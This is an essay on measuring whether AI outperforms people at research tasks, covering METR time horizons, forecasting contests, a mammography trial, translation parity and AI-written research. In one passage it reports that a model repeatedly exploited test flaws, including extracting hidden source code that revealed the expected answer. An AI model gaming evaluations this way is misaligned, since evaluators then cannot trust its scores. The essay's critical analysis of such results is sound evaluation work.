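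METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. For each model, it then calculated the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people deliver the same improvement. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best of these models was better value than people only on small budgets. The human figure is rough because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. Stronger models have also come out since. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, although many weren't very original.

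Beating the human baseline can mean very different things. The baseline was a week's work by two people in the weak-to-strong study and nearly two years of open competition in the speedrun.

### METR's time horizon

METR also tries to compare systems across many tasks at once, by using human working time as the measure of difficulty. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, on which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it arrives at the number:

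1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of two and eight hours count as four. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate as the human time rises, and finds where it crosses 50%.

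The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and b at 1, the agent succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 95% of tasks that take a person about 50 minutes.

The AI critic Gary Marcus considers a 50% success rate too low a bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that models that seem to have outgrown METR's tasks still have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95% success. A low success rate matters less where someone can easily check the results and discard the failures. METR publishes 80% horizons, but a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

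The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon are the time human professionals take, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human time counts only the professionals' successful attempts, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent and the professionals are equally good at 16-hour tasks. The professionals METR timed were also new to each project, so they resemble a new hire or a freelancer more than an experienced member of a research team.

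In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with some of these choices changed. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

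Cheating can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test so often that METR (2026) did not consider any of its estimates robust. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
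| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

A fixed score is objective only if the system earned it by doing the task. Someone had to decide what counted as cheating, and that decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

### The update of November 2026

By spring 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours, and in May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that testers need tasks a model fails in order to find its upper limit. Such tasks are expensive because people have to do them too. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more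 than $1 million.

METR published results on new, harder tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising tenfold each year. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the leading model in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

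That last result supports a claim of superhuman performance more directly than the horizon does, because METR compared how well people and models did on the same tasks. The people were skilled professionals, not the best engineers in the field, and the tasks were mostly software.

Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that no program can score. METR wants to know how far AI can take over AI research, which is the subject of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Much of that research depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

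Models were weaker at designing evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The second description is probably fairer, since it is METR's own and shows progress. Models fell short of people on the philosophical arguments, but part of that shortfall may be disagreement with the human graders, since an argument's quality has no ground truth.

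Agents' weakness at designing evaluations is relevant to the weak-to-strong result. In their technical account, Anthropic's researchers concluded that the bottleneck in such research was moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, agents are best at having and testing ideas, the work that is becoming less scarce.

### An order but no unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI can show how many times more able a system has become, so a tenfold rise in time horizon doesn't establish a tenfold rise in ability. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would call that student 50% better. The test ranks the students but has no unit, meaning a step that represents the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale.

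Horizons are measured in hours, a unit of time rather than ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, had one of about 12. If hours measured ability, the newer release would have added more than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it added a little over one doubling, after many earlier ones. Both interpretations fit the data, and Lewis sees no way to tell which is right.

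Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, has the same problem. It assumes that a model with capability C, on a test of difficulty D, gets the score

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the test separates models. With a equal to 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the test's difficulty, 50% puts it level and 88% puts it two units above. The units come from the choice of curve, and Lewis notes that other curves fit about as well. A more serious concern is the assumption that every test follows a curve of the same shape. Test designers also keep building new tests to separate the latest models, so a steady rise in the index may partly reflect how they choose the difficulty.

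Elo ratings avoid some of this in chess, where being good is nearly the same as winning. But a coding model that outscores another 99.9% of the time is not a thousand times better at writing software, because the purpose of most software isn't to beat other software.

Lewis's argument still allows a system to be called "superhuman", since the word requires only that the system outperform the comparator. But it undermines claims about the size of the lead, such as "twice as good as a top researcher". It also weakens forecasts that extend a line on a chart to predict when AI will pass the best experts, because the shape of the line depends on the scale.

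Researchers can still measure a lead in units that matter for a particular job. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 as an assistant. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This result measures the gap between two assistants on one program, but not the gap between either model and a person, or the gap on any other research task.

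### Tasks that suit a score

METR built its original tasks so that a computer could score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how these tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring makes the tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. None of the tasks involves working with or against anyone else, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalise a mistake. Witkin concludes that METR's graph is almost worthless as a guide to whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

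The choice of tasks matters even more because developers can train models on the same sort of work. If a computer can check answers, it can also reward a model for correct ones, millions of times over. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.

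According to OpenAI's figures from its own research staff, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents working without human help in October 2026 completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The best models do better on METR's tasks, where they succeed on 50% of those that take a person 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes OpenAI's data as evidence that test scores badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

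Some of that gap may come from how people count the hours. METR times newcomers, who are slow because they don't know the project. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster, so the assignment would appear shorter in OpenAI's figures. But a roughly ninefold gap is large, and METR's finding about automatic tests suggests that much of it is real.

Yet OpenAI's data also show that success on the assignments rose along with the scores. Between March and October the success rate doubled for the shorter assignments, from 23% to 46%, and nearly tripled for the longer ones, from 13% to 35%. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons differ widely between fields. Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better at the underlying skill, and that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. By the time GPT-6 Astra saturated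 Tier 4, it had already helped solve open problems in mathematics, which a test with known answers cannot include.

Scores are therefore good evidence of which system is stronger, and fair evidence that the stronger system will also be better at related work that nobody has scored. They are much weaker evidence that the system has surpassed people at that work. A model can get better at choosing research problems every year as its test scores rise, and still be worse at it than an experienced scientist.

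### Research questions with a marking scheme

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed FrontierScience to score something closer to research. Its Olympiad questions have short answers, like those in international science competitions. Its Research questions, written by 45 scientists, are problems that someone with a doctorate might meet during a project and would need at least three to five hours to solve. The public set has 60 of these, split equally between physics, chemistry and biology. One describes a two-stage method for making a plastic that conducts electricity and asks why chemists would use two stages, how the second reaction works and what gives the material its electronic properties.

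The writer of each Research question supplied a 10-point rubric that gives credit for steps in the reasoning as well as the conclusion. An answer needs at least seven points to count as a success. GPT-5 grades the answers, and Wang and colleagues found that AI and human graders gave similar results using the rubric. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad questions and 25% on the Research questions.

Those scores are about a year old, and newer models are far stronger. The scores were also low partly because the writers dropped or changed questions on which OpenAI's models did well. But the difference between the two sets fits METR's finding that models do worse as tasks become more open-ended.

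The rubrics narrow the gap between tests and research in one respect, by letting a grader give credit for an explanation with several parts, which a single number can't capture. They do not test whether a system can find a question worth asking, because the scientist has already done that, and the task requires no new experiment. The answer is also still the scientist's own, so if the accepted explanation of a reaction was wrong and a model gave a better one, it could lose points, just as a chess program could have failed Nolot's ninth position by finding the stronger move. A perfect score would show that a model could explain what 45 scientists already understood about their own specialties. Few people could do that across all three sciences, but it would not show that the model understood any specialty better than the scientist who wrote the question.

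## Judgements checked by later outcomes

Researchers can test a judgement by recording it and later scoring it against what happened. If an oncologist predicts that a drug will shrink a tumour and an AI system predicts that it will fail, a scan three months later shows which of them was right. Unlike an exam, this method can give a system credit for knowing something that the people who wrote the test don't.

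### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is usually a probability, so one outcome seldom settles whether it was a good one. The Brier score, which the consistency experiments used, deals with this by averaging over many questions. The penalty on each one is

(q − o)²

where q is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A chemist who gives a reaction a 70% chance of working scores 0.09 if it works and 0.49 if it fails. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything.

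The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they actually believe. If the chemist believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. With p at 70%, the chemist expects a score of 0.21 from an honest report and 0.30 from claiming certainty. Not every scoring rule favours honesty. If the score were the absolute difference between q and o instead of its square, the chemist would expect 0.42 from honesty and 0.30 from claiming certainty, so exaggerating would give the lower, better score.

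The remaining term, p(1 − p), is the penalty that even a forecaster who knows the exact odds receives. It varies between questions, so two forecasters' scores are comparable only on the same questions or equally hard ones. Comparing them reliably also takes many questions. When the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by only 0.01 on average, and it takes about 340 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

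### Cancers that appear between screenings

Sweden invites women to breast screening every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports a trial of screening with AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

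The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. A tumour like the one in Manheim's example, which the AI detects and the radiologists miss, would eventually be counted as an interval cancer, however anyone had judged the image. Some interval cancers grow only after the scan, but random assignment should spread those evenly between the groups.

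Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The improvement in the detection rate was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. The rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding extra tumours that would never have caused harm would also raise it. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence that screening caught dangerous tumours earlier.

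The trial found that radiologists do better with this AI than without it. Because radiologists made the decisions in both groups, it did not test whether the AI reads mammograms better than they do. If the AI marked a real tumour and the radiologist dismissed it, the cancer counted against the group with AI.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

In research, the closest equivalent is predicting an experiment's result without seeing it. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each one, experts wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task was to pick the real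 abstract from each pair.

The 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time, and the language models averaged 81.4%. Even the people who rated themselves most expert on an item reached 66.2%. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were also using the description of the study. The models tended to find the same items hard, but these overlapped little with the items people found hard.

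This was an early case of AI beating specialists at something close to scientific judgement, but the task was narrow because someone had already designed the study and written out two possible results. The researchers scored a model by which abstract it treated as more probable text. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did very well, so the skill may be general pattern learning that has little to do with how a scientist reasons. The answer counted as correct was the result the study reported, so if that result was a fluke, a model would have been marked wrong for choosing the answer that was true of the brain.

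More demanding tests have given less impressive results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 experiments from physics, chemistry and biology, and many of its questions required a number or an explanation. Models were right 14% to 26% of the time and experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging when their predictions would be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they thought unpredictable to about 80% on those they thought most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the results. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments by relying on the experts' predictions, but not the models'. The models' confidence was reliable in BrainBench, perhaps because Luo and colleagues calculated it from the models' probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it.

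Those models are about a year old. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested newer ones as agents, with web access and up to eight hours to run calculations. In one task, 13 versions of a chemical reaction differed only in one additive, and the agent had to rank them by how much product they gave. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. The best agent averaged 0.478 on the 100 public tasks. Giving GPT-6 Astra more time to reason made its runs nearly five times as long without improving its score.

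The agents' rankings correlated at 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. Someone without the measurements who took the agents' agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. The earlier test that relied on the majority view of three chemists had the same problem. The main comparison is with random ranking, so these scores don't show whether the agents are better or worse than chemists at the same task.

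### Predicting which idea will work

Choosing between research ideas is closer to what a senior scientist does, and it is convenient to test in machine learning because experiments there are quick. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts and an AI system to predict which of two ideas from published papers beat the other on more of the benchmarks used to test both. The system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier pairs and able to look up papers, was right on 64.4% of 45 pairs about language processing. A majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9%, which is about chance.

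Those percentages mean that the system got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the experts got 22. When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate expert on each topic, the experts got 27 right, two fewer than the system. Picking the best expert after seeing the results overstates human accuracy, but 45 pairs are too few to say much about the best researchers. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each pair. The system did about as well (63.6%) on a small set of unpublished ideas, which makes it unlikely that it had simply seen the answers.

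*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) defined success as a higher score on one benchmark's public leaderboard. A small model trained for the task picked the higher-scoring idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such predictions are useful by having a model choose which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. This raised the agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments first.

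*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the best result for AI against experts. Models and 24 human experts worked on the same eight machine-learning problems, aiming to reach a given score with less computing time. They proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

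By this measure, the model was superhuman compared with the best of a few experts per problem, but it had a clear score to guide it. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two older models fell by about half. They also noticed that the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. No submission from the models or the experts contained a component that was new to the literature.

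### Running the experiments that came last

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) let agents choose their own experiments, whereas in all the earlier studies somebody else chose the problem. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team. The models set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the probability that it would pass, and ranked each set of five from most to least worthwhile. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

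Kanke measured success in two ways: whether the result passed its threshold, and whether three AI auditors considered the experiment sound and valuable. The agents forecast better than a baseline that used only how often experiments on the other papers passed (Brier scores of 0.192 and 0.240, where lower is better). But a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals forecast about as well as the agents.

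The agents' rankings were less useful. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment the agent had written down first was the favourite about as often.

Passing a threshold is also a poor definition of success. For one paper, four proposals tested the same idea, and the AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three proposals had set their threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. The results show that agents have some foresight, but not how it compares with a researcher's, because no humans competed.

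### AI against expert forecasters

Comparisons between AI and people are much further along for forecasts of world events such as elections, conflicts and economic figures. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of the ten best AI bots with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

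| Season | Bot team's score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The two teams scored about the same in summer 2026 (p = 0.935), although results varied so much between questions that either team could be modestly better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants, an AI took first place for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

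The other main comparison is with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for the difficulty of the newer questions the AI systems answered.

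Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this in *Not So Fast*, which compares it to a race that one side left two years ago. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Dominus (2026) raises a different problem in *The Copier Line*. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters on the site, including the superforecasters and the leading AI system, clearly beat that price, so a system could have matched the leaders on those questions by copying it.

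The Metaculus results support the same conclusion and don't depend on old human forecasts. The best AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters, after trailing badly in mid-2025. There is not yet good evidence that the AI systems are ahead.

### Proposals that nobody tries

Outcomes can take years. The mammography trial enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its results in January 2026, so they describe an AI system that was at least three years old by then. Researchers can avoid the wait by asking a model about events that happened after its training data ended, but an agent with web access may find the answers online. Because of this risk, Tu and colleagues added 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, and nearly all the agents still did better than chance on them.

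A more serious problem is that many research decisions never produce an outcome. If a radiologist misses a woman's cancer, follow-up can expose the mistake because she will probably fall ill, but a rejected research proposal produces no results to check. Suppose a funding panel and an AI each choose 10 proposals out of 100 and agree on four. If the funder funds only the panel's 10, it can later score all of the panel's choices but only four of the AI's, even though the other six might include the best project of the 100.

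The funder could also pay for the AI's choices, or for a random sample of the rejected proposals, though this would mean backing some that look weak. Kanke could afford to run everything because five experiments cost about $15 to $24, including the agent's own work, but nobody can afford to run every proposed clinical trial or particle accelerator experiment.

Some researchers use citations instead, since almost every published paper has a citation count. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to judge which ideas would have more impact. Its advantage held when the papers had similar authors, dates and topics, so it was not just recognising famous names. But citations measure attention, and a paper can get more of it because its field is crowded or because others are correcting it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead counts an AI's proposal as a match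 if researchers later pursued something like it, but acknowledges that a proposal nobody pursued could still be valuable. Both measures would penalise a system for spotting an important idea that the field had overlooked.

Even perfect forecasts would not show that a system can choose a question worth asking. The best achievable Brier score, p(1 − p), is close to zero for an experiment with an obvious result and rises to its worst value, 0.25, when the result could go either way. An agent scored on forecasts of its own proposed experiments would therefore do best by proposing ones that teach nobody anything. Kanke's agents leaned slightly in that direction, as their first choices passed the threshold 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. Luo and colleagues worry that scientists might drop a study because a model predicts it will fail. That study could be the one most worth running if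 the model is wrong because the literature it learned from is wrong.

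## Ratings by experts who do not know the author

When the outcome won't be known in time, researchers usually ask experts which of two pieces of work is better, without telling them who produced each. Hiding the author stops reviewers from marking work down because a machine made it, but it does not help them notice mistakes, as became clear in 2018 from a claim about machine translation.

### A claim of parity in translation

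*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's newest program translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual online workers rated how accurately each English sentence conveyed the Chinese, on a slider from 0 to 100. They saw the sentences one at a time and out of order. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the program's scores and the translators', and found none.

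This definition makes parity easier to reach with a weak test, because a real difference is less likely to be statistically significant when there are fewer ratings. Hassan and colleagues were otherwise careful. They followed the field's best practice, warned that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text, and published their data, which two other teams used within months to re-examine the claim.

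For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk hired professional translators to choose between the program's translation and a human one. When the translators judged the accuracy of single sentences, they chose the program's version 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they judged whole articles, they chose the program's version 37% of the time and the human one 52%, a statistically significant difference. The program translated each sentence separately, so its translation could be inconsistent across an article without any single sentence looking wrong. In one article, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the program gave it three different names, one beginning with "Twitter".

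The choice of text had also helped the program. Half of the 2,001 test sentences were originally English, so the program was translating them back from Chinese translations, which tend to be simpler than original writing. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found that raters significantly preferred the human translation to the program's only when the sentence was first written in Chinese.

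Toral's team also compared two kinds of rater. Two professional translators saw a wide gap between the human and machine versions. Three bilingual researchers with no training in translation saw a smaller one, which was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, as measured by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_A − P_E) / (1 − P_E)

Here P_A is how often the raters agree and P_E is how often they would agree by chance. Even the professionals often disagreed about individual sentences. Their kappa was 0.254, and the others' was 0.130. If "better", "worse" and "equal" were equally common verdicts, the professionals would have agreed about 50% of the time and the others about 42%, compared with 33% by chance.

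In a longer re-evaluation, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) added a count of errors. They found at least one error in 118 of 150 sentences translated by the program and in 81 of the same 150 translated by professionals. They also ordered a second professional translation, which the supplier had edited heavily to make the English fluent. It had errors in 103 sentences, and raters did not significantly prefer its accuracy to the program's. The program was therefore close to one professional translation and clearly behind another, so the result could have depended on which one it was compared with.

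In 2019, the main annual evaluation of machine translation began using only texts originally written in the source language and showing raters the surrounding document. An English–Czech program that had beaten the human translation in 2018 now scored significantly lower than the human translation.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Judging a one-page research proposal is somewhat like judging an isolated sentence, because the reviewer can't see the experiment that would expose its faults. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing $300 each to write one proposal within ten days. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in one style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from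 the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

The 79 reviewers, also researchers in the field, wrote 298 reviews. They rated the AI's ideas significantly more novel than the human ones. They also seemed to find the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure.

This study compared the agent's best ideas from a large batch with single attempts by people. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 (5%) were not near-duplicates. It ranked those and submitted the top few, so the result doesn't measure what share of its ideas were good.

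In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas were good by recruiting 43 researchers to carry them out. They randomly assigned 24 researchers an AI idea and 19 a human one, without telling them which. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code. The table gives the average scores for the same 43 ideas, on a scale of 1 to 10.

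| Measure | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. On effectiveness, for example, the AI ideas went from leading by 1.2 points to trailing by 0.7. The human ideas kept almost the same scores on three of the measures, so the second group of reviewers was not simply stricter.

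The AI ideas lost their advantage in the final scores, but 43 projects were too few to show whether the human ideas were better. If every review counts as a separate observation, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. But each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project are not independent. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, no difference was significant.

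*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a review from September 2026, found no later results for either test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so the scores are poor evidence about the ideas of current models. They are better evidence about the judgment of the reviewers, who were active researchers assessing work in their own field. Their scores for the proposals correlated only weakly with the scores for the finished projects. Among the AI ideas, proposals that scored higher on excitement tended to lead to papers that scored lower on it.

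### Using AI as the judge

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so many researchers ask an AI model to do the rating. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on an unusually large scale in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the scientific puzzle from each paper, leaving out the paper's own hypotheses. Another 26 models proposed answers, and each scientist rated five of them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt the idea. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

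Three AI judges then rated the hypotheses on the same scale. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, so each judge accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges gave nearly everything scores slightly above the middle of the scale, and urging them to use extreme scores barely changed this.

Part of the shortfall must come from the scientists' ratings, since each was one person's opinion. If half the variation in those ratings were noise, even a judge that knew the true quality of every idea would reach a correlation of only 0.71. That is still twice the AI judges' correlation, although those were 2025 models and newer ones may do better.

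Bao and colleagues also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of pairs, its biology version picked the idea that a scientist had rated more novel. For comparison, two reviewers who assess the same two submissions at a conference agree on which is better about 61% of the time. The model may predict scientists' opinions quite well, but the two figures come from different tasks. The scientists rated only AI ideas, so the study can't show whether human ideas would have scored higher.

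AI judges may also favour work that AI helped to write. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 research proposals from student teams, some of which had worked with AI. Human reviewers rated proposals written with and without AI about equally, but GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to those written with AI.

This matters for the largest comparison of AI and human papers so far. Between August and November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. People chose the broad topics and set the budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses and ran the experiments. Times Higher Education reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) says that the rigour scores came from two of Google's Gemini models,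 not from human experts. The models read the text of 202 agent papers and 202 similar human preprints with the authors' names removed.

A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives the average scores out of 10:

| Measure | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
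| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The score of 9.32 is hard to believe. Elsewhere in the same project, 68% of 552 abstracts reporting a null result presented it as proof of no effect, which is a basic statistical error. A journal the agents had set up flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. All 21 set-ups of text-only AI judges tried in the study failed a simple check using papers with scrambled words. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

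The evidence that the agents' work was less original is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a general impression of novelty. The study compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers on continual learning, the problem of getting models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. About 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents'. And 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the best existing method, compared with 11% of the agents'. But leading conferences had accepted all the human papers, so the gap between the agents and ordinary researchers is probably smaller.

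### AI papers in peer review

Peer review avoids the problem of AI judges, at least when the reviewers do the work themselves. The AI Scientist is a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In 2025, researchers submitted three papers by its second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, one paper received an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short of the threshold. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand.

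The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. Three papers of ordinary quality would therefore get about two acceptances on average, and one or none about 22% of the time. The information scientist Jodi Schneider says in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could have done as well. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, found some of its ideas creative, but the papers also had invented references and duplicated figures.

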